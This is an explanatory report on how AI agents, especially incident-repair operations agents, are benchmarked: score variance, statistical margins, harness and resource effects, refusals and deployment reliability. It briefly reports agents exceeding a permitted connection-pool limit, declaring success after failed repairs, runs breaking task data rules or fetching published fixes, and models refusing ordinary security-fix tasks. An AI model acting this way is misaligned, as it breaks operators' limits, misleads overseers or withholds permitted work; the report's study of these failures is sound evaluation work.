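Fu and colleagues found that about half of the 672 failures after a full repair occurred because the service had not yet recovered. Often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent still had to clean up. In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule. In 38 runs, it fixed a pool of database connections and then raised the pool's size above the permitted limit.

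Runs in which the agent left the system alone after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% when it made further changes. The delay before it declared itself finished made an even larger difference:

| Time from full repair to declaration | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |

An agent can finish at once if it sees a healthy service but has a reason to continue if it still sees errors, so a long delay is partly a sign of trouble. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that agents should always stop sooner. Fu and colleagues checked whether harder tasks explained it by comparing runs of the same task. Quick declarations did better on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, by 20 points on average. But one run of a task can still be harder than another, for example if the agent did more damage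 in it.

Many agents stopped too early and others did too much, so a fixed waiting time would not solve both problems. Fu and colleagues instead recommend that agents check the service under load and leave a working repair alone, which may mean waiting several minutes for a backlog to clear without changing another setting.

### More reasoning helps only a little

Giving agents more time to reason did little to raise their scores. Eight of the models had the same five reasoning settings, with 480 runs at each:

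| Reasoning setting | Passed | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.2% | $1.46 |
| Medium | 40.0% | $1.76 |
| High | 40.2% | $2.23 |
| Extra high | 41.9% | $2.63 |
| Maximum | 43.8% | $3.38 |

The gain from the lowest setting to the highest was 4.6 points, with an interval from −4.8 to +13.8, so the true effect could be a small loss or a useful gain. The cost rose 2.3 times, and the highest setting was best for only three of the eight models.

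With more reasoning, pass rates rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults and fell by 3.1 points on tasks with one. Fu and colleagues say that the benefit does not grow with task complexity, but these figures suggest that it does. More reasoning might help an agent find a second fault, although 20 tasks are too few to be confident of that. On the single Saleor task, the pass rate fell by 29 points, or seven fewer successes in 24 runs.

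Muse Spark 1.3, which is not in the table, appears to be an exception. Its score rose from 23% at the lowest of its six settings to 42% at the highest. However, the chart that contradicts the results by task shows only 25% at the highest setting, so the exception is uncertain.

A more expensive model doesn't reliably score higher. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 40% on the diagnosis benchmark ITBench-AA, though GLM-5.1 cost $1.23 per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.70. Claude Opus 4.7 scored seven points higher and cost $5.38 per task.

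## How much results change when the same test is repeated

An agent's score can change between runs even when nobody has changed the agent or the test, which is called *run-to-run variation*. The score also depends on *task sampling*, meaning which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. A developer can measure run-to-run variation by repeating each task, but has to test the agent on more tasks to learn how it would do on those the benchmark leaves out.

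### Why identical runs diverge

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely token, so two runs with the same input should produce the same output.

Repeated runs of the same test often don't produce identical output, even at temperature 0, because the servers that run large models add up long lists of rounded numbers in an order that can depend on the hardware and on the other requests they are handling. The order affects the rounding, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. For an agent using the model DeepSWE-preview,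 the median point at which two runs diverged was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very early in a long run.

One of their examples shows how such a difference grows. The task was to change a class in Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop over its pages. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agent that wrote "search" looked in one file, found the right class, and inserted the new code where it broke the file's syntax. The agent that wrote "check" searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and solved the task.

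Operations agents' results can also vary because the system they investigate changes between runs. Pods restart at slightly different moments, log lines arrive in a different order, and SREGym picks its background disturbances at random. Even a model that always gave the same output for the same input would receive different input on each run.

### How far scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two harnesses. Each model-harness pair attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in all. Within each set of ten repeats, the best score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. Qwen3-32B in one harness scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature.

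The range between the best and worst of ten scores is larger than the usual difference between two scores. The median standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from their average, was 1.5 points, so two scores from the same agent would differ by about 1.7 points on average. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

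Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks because there are fewer tasks to average out luck. If individual tasks varied as much as they did in this experiment, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 points on SREGym's 90 problems and 7.5 points on Incident-Arena's 20. These figures are extrapolated from older coding models, but GPT-6 Astra's results imply a similar standard deviation on Incident-Arena, 7.7 points with one attempt at each task.

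A common approximation gives the number of times each agent must repeat the whole benchmark for a real gap to show up reliably (with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level):

repetitions per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / gap)²

If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across repetitions, detecting a two-point gap between agents takes 9 repetitions per agent, and detecting a one-point gap takes 36. Scores vary more on Incident-Arena, so confirming Astra's five-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 there would take about 40 repetitions per agent, and each had only 15. Even 40 repetitions would only show which agent is better on the 20 tasks tested.

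An agent's average score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate web pages, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. About 24 tasks went from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass, so the average didn't change. A list of the tasks that the agent failed in one run would include many that it can sometimes pass.

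Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 108 long professional tasks. They excluded runs that broke for technical reasons, such as a dead test machine, and graded each remaining run as pass, partial or fail. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46% of tasks got different grades across runs.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated a single task far more often. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so it could show small differences in quality that a pass-or-fail grade would miss. Three agents each worked with two open-weight models, and each pairing made 52 attempts.

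The typical standard deviation within one pairing was 0.0107, slightly more than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. (These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's data rules. The seven highest scores in the experiment all came from those ten.)

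The agents in this experiment were close in quality, and a larger difference would take fewer runs to detect. Replacing one model with a larger one raised the average score by 0.0091. This improvement was clear over 52 runs, but if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

Making a few attempts was much more useful for getting a good result than for ranking agents. Keeping the best valid program from three attempts raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493. An agent that repairs a live system can't easily do this, because each attempt changes the system the next one would start from.

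### Why some tests hardly vary

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found almost no run-to-run variation. The study ran each of 150 tasks ten times at temperature 0 on two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Results changed between runs on one task for the smaller Llama model, three for the larger one and four for Gemini, or 0.7 to 2.7% of the tasks.

The contrast comes from the tasks rather than from temperature, since coding agents also varied at temperature 0. In each function-calling task, the model reads a request and a list of available functions, then writes the function calls that would carry out the request. A program compares those calls with the accepted answers without executing them. The model responds once and sees no result, so a small difference between runs has little opportunity to grow.

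An Incident-Arena run, by comparison, averages 68 steps and 4.0 million tokens. If a repeated run had a 1% chance of departing from the original at each step, about half of repeated runs would have departed by step 68. An agent has far more chances to diverge than a model that answers once, though not every departure changes the outcome. Chen and colleagues warn against applying their result to agents whose errors arise over many steps.

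They also changed the wording or formatting of the prompts without changing their meaning, for instance by removing extra spaces, and report that this caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same prompt. That ratio is misleading because it compares the variation in single tasks after the prompt changes with the variation in the average of 150 tasks after rerunning, and averages vary less. In the single-task figures in their appendix, changing the prompt caused roughly one to four times as much variation as rerunning it.

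### More runs or more tasks

If a benchmark has *n* tasks and an agent attempts each of them *r* times, the two uncertainties combine like this:

variance of the score = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *r*)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. *B* measures how much the agent's true success rate differs between tasks, and *W* measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs reduce only the part of the variance that contains *W*.

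The variation in an agent's score from repeating a test can be small. In an experiment in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 10 tasks every time, 83 never, and the other 35 some of the time. The attempts were split into two sessions of 512 runs, with 103 successful runs in one and 97 in the other. The standard deviation from repeating a session was 1.0 percentage point. The usual formula, which treats all runs as independent and equally likely to succeed, gives 1.75 points. From the same figures, the uncertainty due to using these 128 tasks instead of others like them is about 2.9 points, nearly three times the uncertainty from repeating a session.

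Task sampling matters even more on Incident-Arena. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 74%. (A method for calculating such intervals should capture the true value in about 95% of experiments.) Fu and colleagues obtained the interval by repeatedly drawing 20 tasks at random from their own 20, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average each time. Running more trials, as they suggest, would hardly narrow the interval for Astra's overall rate. With 15 runs per task, run-to-run variation contributes a standard deviation of about 2 points and task sampling about 8. Even with unlimited runs per task, the interval would extend roughly 16 points either way.

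Comparing two agents on the same tasks usually gives a more precise result, because a hard task lowers both scores. Here it added little precision, because Astra and Opus 5.5 failed on such different tasks. In the task-by-task comparison, Astra led by 5 points, plus or minus about 20. Fu and colleagues would need roughly 600 tasks to show reliably that Astra is better on tasks of this kind.

Choosing the best of several results also inflates a score. Fu and colleagues report 64.3% in their abstract for the best model configuration, while Astra averaged 59% over its five reasoning settings. With only 60 runs per setting, even if all five were equally good, the highest of their scores would still be about 64% on average, by chance.

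Grading can add variation even when the agents' work stays the same. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents speed up 32 scientific programs. Timing the same finished programs again changed an agent's score by about 1.5 points. Having the agents repeat the work changed scores more, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview, though three runs per agent give only a rough estimate. Those two agents scored 47.2% and 45.2%, so their scores don't reliably show which is better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the top score, 67.4%, and its lead over agents without a Claude model is much more certain. Even the low end of the interval puts it 13.4 points ahead of all of them.

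### How certain SREGym's gap is

The largest gap in Clark and colleagues' results, 46 points for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, rests on 65 successes in 102 runs on the 34 ported problems (63.7%) and 7 in 39 runs on the 13 new failures (17.9%). The margin of error for a difference between two rates is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of independent observations. If every run counts as independent, *n*₁ is 102, *n*₂ is 39, and the margin is about 15 points. The gap would then lie between 31 and 61 points.

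That margin is too narrow, because three runs on one problem tend to give similar results. An agent that doesn't check the disk on its first attempt will probably not check it on its third. Counting each problem as a single observation reduces the numbers to 34 and 13 and widens the margin to about 26 points, for a range of 19 to 72. This overstates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the three runs always agree.

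The right margin depends on the share of the variation that lies between problems, *B* / (*B* + *W*). With three runs per problem, it is the narrower margin multiplied by √(1 + 2 × share). The share was about 66% for the 128 coding tasks. If it were similar for SREGym's problems, the margin would be about 23 points.

The same calculation for all four agents gives:

| Agent, quiet system | Gap, ported to new | Margin if runs are independent | Margin if each problem counts once |
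|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 46 points | ±15 | ±26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 42 points | ±15 | ±26 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 33 points | ±17 | ±29 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 17 points | ±13 | ±22 |

For the three strongest agents, the gap is larger than even the wider margin, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The size of the gap is much less certain. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 has a measured gap of 46 points, but the results are also compatible with a true gap of 25 points or 65. That measured gap is also the largest of the four, and the largest of several estimates tends to be too high.

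The agents' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all of them attempted the same 13 new failures. If those happened to be unusually hard examples of their kind, every agent's gap would be too large. Clark and colleagues also built the 13 rather than drawing them at random, and some, such as the metastable failures, share a design. The margins therefore describe what might happen with other problems built in a similar way, but are little guide to failures in general.

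Claude Code's results show how much a score based on 13 problems can change. On the new failures with background disturbances, its score rose from 28.2% to 48.7%, a difference of only eight runs out of 39. Going from almost always failing three of the problems to almost always passing them would be enough to cause that rise.

Task sampling can't explain this rise, because the problems were the same in both settings. If all the runs were independent, the 20.5-point rise would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance alone could barely explain it. Repeated runs on the same problem probably vary less than that, which makes pure chance less likely. But this was the largest of twelve changes (four agents on three groups of problems), and one of twelve is likely to look surprising. The disturbances may also have helped on a few particular problems. Those eight runs took about 20 points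 off Claude Code's 33-point gap. The rest of the drop, to 3 points, came from the agent doing worse on the ported problems.

SREGym would need about 145 problems in each group to reduce the margin for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 to 10 points, if each problem is counted once.

### Passing every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has the same average as one that solves every task half of the time. Comparing pass@1 with pass^k distinguishes them. If an agent makes *m* attempts at each task and *c* of them succeed, the estimates are:

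pass@1 = average over tasks of *c* / *m*

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of five attempts. The task contributes 3/5, or 0.6, to pass@1. There are ten ways to choose two of the five attempts, and both attempts succeeded in three of those pairs, so the task contributes 3/10, or 0.3, to pass^2.

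In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on video game logic, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 had the same pass@1, 34.7%, but differed in how consistently they solved tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 22.2% of the tasks in all three attempts, while Kimi-K3 solved 15.3%. This difference amounts to only a few tasks, so it could be chance.

GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 0.59 and a pass^3 of 0.41 on Incident-Arena. If all 20 tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^3 would have been 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59, or 0.21. If it had either always passed or always failed each task, its pass^3 would have been 0.59. Its result was about halfway between these extremes.

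The value is well above 0.21 because Astra's failures cluster in a few tasks. It failed 123 of its 300 runs, and 73 of those failures came from just five tasks. It never passed four of them and passed the fifth twice in 15 attempts. On the other 15 tasks, it passed 78% of its runs. One of the five, split-sequencer, was hard for every agent, with only two passes in 150 runs. The other four all involve the same pair of database and membership faults that Opus 5.5 handled better.

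The same pattern appears for other models:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

GPT-6 Sol scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on pass@1 and slightly lower on pass^3, but both differences are too small to mean much. Fu and colleagues calculated pass^3 by cubing each task's pass rate. This gives a slightly higher value than the formula with combinations, which gives 0.39 for Astra. Some of the inconsistency may come from the different reasoning settings rather than chance.

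Coding agents can be more consistent than operations agents with a similar average score. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5% in one harness and solved 49.1% of its tasks in all five attempts. Astra's pass^5 on Incident-Arena, the equivalent measure, was 33%. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to live systems, but the comparison shows that pass@1 is a poor guide to consistency.

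For an operations team, pass^3 applies when the same incident happens three times. If three different incidents are drawn at random from Incident-Arena's tasks, Astra's chance of resolving all three is 0.21, no matter how concentrated its failures are in particular tasks. The concentration helps only if the team can recognize the incidents Astra usually fails to resolve and give them to an engineer.

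## How computing resources, agent software and benchmark versions change scores

Repeating a test averages out random variation but not differences in test conditions. If one agent's test machines have too little memory, all of its runs are affected, and more runs only give a more precise estimate of its score under that handicap. Differences in the harness, the benchmark version or the rules for counting interrupted runs can bias a comparison in the same way.

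### Memory and processor limits

In February 2026, Anthropic measured how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard and that pod errors, most unrelated to the model's ability, were ending up to 6% of tasks.

The cause was how Kubernetes enforced the limits. Kubernetes guarantees each container a certain amount of memory and kills it if it exceeds a set maximum. Anthropic had set both the guarantee and the maximum to the amount Terminal-Bench recommends for each task, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a different provider, whose machines allowed short spikes.

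Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from this strict one to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks:

| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

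Providing up to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes. It barely raised the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would not have reached a correct solution anyway.

Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest presumably came from agents using methods that had not been possible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

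A tight memory limit can favor one agent over another even if both understand the problem equally well. In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a standard set of Python data libraries. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory.

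The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where problems need less memory. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Other Claude models showed the same trend to varying degrees, but Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously.

Anthropic recommends setting the maximum computing resources above the guaranteed amount, but only by so much that any difference in score is within chance. It also advises skepticism about leads of less than three points unless the test conditions are known to match.

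Hardware can also disturb a live operations test. Tian and colleagues ran most of SRE-Marathon on a single virtual machine with 32 GB of memory. They had to keep Kubernetes' own database in memory because slow disk writes were making the cluster unstable. Otherwise, agents might have faced incidents that weren't part of the test. Agents also use the cluster's resources. In Clark and colleagues' runs, about a fifth of the commands Codex used to change the system started temporary containers, mainly to test network connections. These containers could not have run on a cluster without spare capacity.

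### How Terminal-Bench changed

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since revised both the tasks and the resources:

| Version | Tasks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0, 2026 | 74 | Harder tasks from a wider range of work |
| 4.0, August 2026 | 66 | More time and resources, 19 repaired tasks, 8 removed |
| 4.1, in use by November 2026 | 66 | Updated graders |

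According to *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), nine of the 28 faulty tasks relied on outside software or data that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task, for example, asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points from the repairs, the most of any agent shown. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings.

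For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a reviewer of the benchmark, explains that agents had been failing some tasks only because the budget was too small for the work.

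The Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks because the latest models always solved them, two because models refused them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also adopted a rule for version numbers:

- A change in the first number means that agents must run the benchmark again, because the tasks or their environment have changed.
- A change in the second number means that saved work needs new grades.
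- A change in the third number leaves old results valid.

For version 4.1, Artificial Analysis only had to regrade the work it had saved from version 4.0, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The updated graders accept some solutions that were wrongly rejected before, and they are harder to cheat. Version 2.1, which predates the rule, changed instructions and resources, so its results required new runs even though only the second number changed.

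Scores from different versions of a benchmark are not comparable, because the same agent can score differently on each. According to Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Fable 5 running in Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. No fixed conversion between the versions is possible, because the drop varies by model. Grok 4.5 lost 61.5 points and fell behind Opus 4.8, which it had narrowly led.

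Removing tasks can change a score by itself. An agent that solves 25 of version 3.0's 74 tasks scores 33.8%. Suppose it solved the two tasks that were removed for being too easy. If it failed the other six removed tasks, it would score 34.8% on the remaining 66, but if it solved all eight, it would score 25.8%.

### The same model in different harnesses

A tester has to keep the model the same to isolate the effect of a harness. On SREGym, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 beat Stratus with the same model by six points without background disturbances and by about 14 points with them. If all the runs were independent, each gap would have a margin of error of about eight points, so only the larger gap is clearly more than chance.

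Stratus has its own tools for querying metrics and traces, and it condenses monitoring data before the model reads it. Claude Code diagnosed more failures correctly, although it had to find the data sources and write its own queries. In a quiet system, it used 1.8 times as many tokens per run as Stratus.

The differences were much larger on SRE-Marathon, with its stream of overlapping faults. These are the scores of the nine harnesses that Tian and colleagues ran with both models:

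| Harness | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 41.3 | 31.3 |
| ORBIT | 25.6 | 25.9 |
| ReAct | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| RAG | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| OpsMem | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| COCA | 19.6 | 28.0 |
| Claude Code | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Codex | 8.1 | 20.4 |
| OpenSRE | 3.7 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 scored from 3.7 to 41.3. The two models' averages over the nine harnesses are almost equal, at 20.0 and 19.3. But Kimi K2.5 was 10 points ahead in Keep-agent and 12 points behind in Codex, so a test in only one of these harnesses would have been misleading.

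Comparing RAG with Keep-agent is close to a controlled experiment because both use the same prompt, the same retrieval method and one model call per turn. In RAG, the model also has to group the alerts, whereas in Keep-agent, fixed rules do most of the grouping. With Kimi K2.5, the rules raised the share of faults with correctly grouped alerts from 43% to 78%, and the score rose by 18 points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the score rose by 23 points. Much of Keep-agent's lead therefore comes from ordinary software. ORBIT also groups alerts with fixed code before it calls the model, which probably explains why its two scores are nearly identical.

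Harnesses matter less in many coding tests. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as repeating a run, while changing the model altered the outcome of 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points.

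They did find exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. The cap on response length seems to be part of the reason. When a response reached the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Reaching the cap ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

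Cost varied more consistently than success in some of these comparisons. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that success rates differed by at most eight points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the harness mainly affected cost, and mostly for certain models.

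The harness has a larger effect on success in other coding and office tasks. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across harnesses.

A time limit can make a slow harness look incapable. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving OpenAI models from Codex to another harness, Terminus-2, lowered accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. SRE-Marathon's 110-second limit on each turn may also explain some of its differences between harnesses.

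### Whether the harness is part of what the score measures

A *confounder* is a second difference that gets mixed up with the one a test is meant to measure. In model comparisons, the harness is a confounder. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. If only the model's name were reported, these would look like conflicting results for the same model.

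A company that buys an operations agent gets the model and the harness together, so a score meant for that company should measure both. If fixed rules group alerts better than a model does, a good product should use them, and there is no reason to subtract their contribution from its score.

Testing every model in one harness makes a comparison cleaner, but the harness can still suit some models better than others, as the results for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna show. Testing each model in several harnesses and publishing all the results would be fairer but more expensive, and testers would still have to choose which harnesses to include.

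In either case, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark is a confounder, because it affects the score but customers will not use it. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers connected the harness badly.

Benchmarks can also configure the same harness so differently that they test rather different agents, as SREGym and SRE-Marathon did with Claude Code. On SREGym, Claude Code could run general shell commands, which made up about 15% of its tool calls. For SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues turned off its shell and web tools, limited it to 40 model calls per turn, and started a new session every turn, so its only memory was a folder of notes it had written.

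### Refusals and timeouts

Artificial Analysis gives a score of zero to runs that run out of time or are blocked by the model provider's safety system. It repeats a blocked run up to ten times before scoring it zero, but it does not repeat a run that the model itself ends by refusing.

The company publishes the share of blocked runs, which is the most that refusals could have lowered the score. For example, an agent that scores 50% with 5% of its runs blocked would have scored at most 55% without the blocks.

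When a model refuses a request, some harnesses switch to another model, often a less capable one. Artificial Analysis grades these runs normally, so some successes listed under the first model may depend on the second.

A task's wording alone can make a model refuse it. Ruby on Rails (2026), a web framework project, tested coding models and found that Gemini 3.7 Flash refused to fix a security flaw because of how the bug report described it. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task written like a security test report, but Ruby on Rails (2026) later found that its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in the same report. Fable 5's three failed attempts were nearly 5% of the 63 runs, and the two models' overall scores were only two points apart.

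Operations agents could face similar refusals, since a wrong database password or blocked traffic can look like the result of an attack. For the service's users, a refused incident is still unresolved, so zero is the right score. Repeating a blocked run ten times may even be too generous, because each retry prolongs the outage. To estimate what a model can do, though, testers need to report refusals separately from failed attempts.

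Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the maintainers withdrew a leading result from OpenBlock Labs, which had allowed 30 minutes for every task, though most had a five-minute limit. OpenBlock's agent returned to first place after a new run with the correct limits, so its first place had not depended on the extra time. The maintainers still classify changing time limits as cheating, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*.

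Eight hours is a reasonable limit for a hard programming task, but it is too long for an operations agent to take to restore a website. SREGym's 30-minute limit reflects that urgency. The limit also affects the reported average repair time, because Clark and colleagues include runs that time out and count them as taking 30 minutes. Some delays may have causes outside the agent. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when demand is high, though it has not measured the effect.

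### What makes two scores comparable

Two scores can be compared directly only if the settings match, apart from the one under study. A published result should therefore state:

- **Benchmark:** its version, the exact tasks, the grader's version and the rule for passing.
- **Model:** its release and provider, the reasoning setting, the maximum response length and any other model that took over after a refusal.
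- **Harness:** its release, available tools, memory between sessions and any code added to connect it to the benchmark.
- **Resources:** guaranteed and maximum memory and processor time, and the size of the cluster in a live test.
- **Network access:** whether the agent could reach the internet. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix, so they discarded those runs.
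- **Limits:** the time, number of steps, tokens and money allowed.
- **Incident conditions:** the traffic, the schedule of background disturbances and how long each fault remains active.
- **Counting:** the number of attempts at each task, and how the testers treated crashes, timeouts, refusals and repeated runs.

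## What the gaps say about reliable deployment

An agent is *reliable* for a service if it dependably resolves the incidents the service will have and does only limited harm when it fails. An average benchmark score doesn't measure this. For example, two agents might each resolve 60% of the same tasks, but when they fail, one hands the task to an engineer and the other deletes data.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can be catastrophic. They divide it into four properties:

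- *Consistency:* the agent gets similar results when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness:* it copes with a reworded request or a tool that times out.
- *Predictability:* its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- *Safety:* when it does fail, the harm stays within bounds.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems. Roughly, this means people should be able to restore the system after a mistake and control or stop the agent.

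Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety from how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging hides rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. The second agent would be much worse for a production database.

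How reliable an agent has to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own.

### The argument against unattended repair

The case against letting an agent repair every incident unattended has four premises:

1. An agent's success rate differs greatly between types of failure.
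2. No one knows exactly which types a service will meet next.
3. Agents often do not recognize that they have failed.
4. A wrong repair can make an outage worse.

If all four are true, a high average score offers little protection. The agent will eventually face an incident of a type it handles badly. It may then make the wrong change and report success, so engineers learn of the problem only when users complain again. An agent could still be allowed to repair some incidents alone, but a high average doesn't justify giving it authority over all of them.

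Each premise also faces a serious objection: models improve quickly, most incidents may be routine, software can check and undo an agent's changes, and human engineers make mistakes too.

### Progress between model generations

Clark and colleagues measured the 46-point gap between familiar and new failures using an agent with a model from early 2026. Newer agents such as Devin Oncall probably do better, so applying the 46-point figure to current agents probably overstates the problem.

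Agents can score higher without becoming much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Accuracy improved much more than reliability, which rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. But consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

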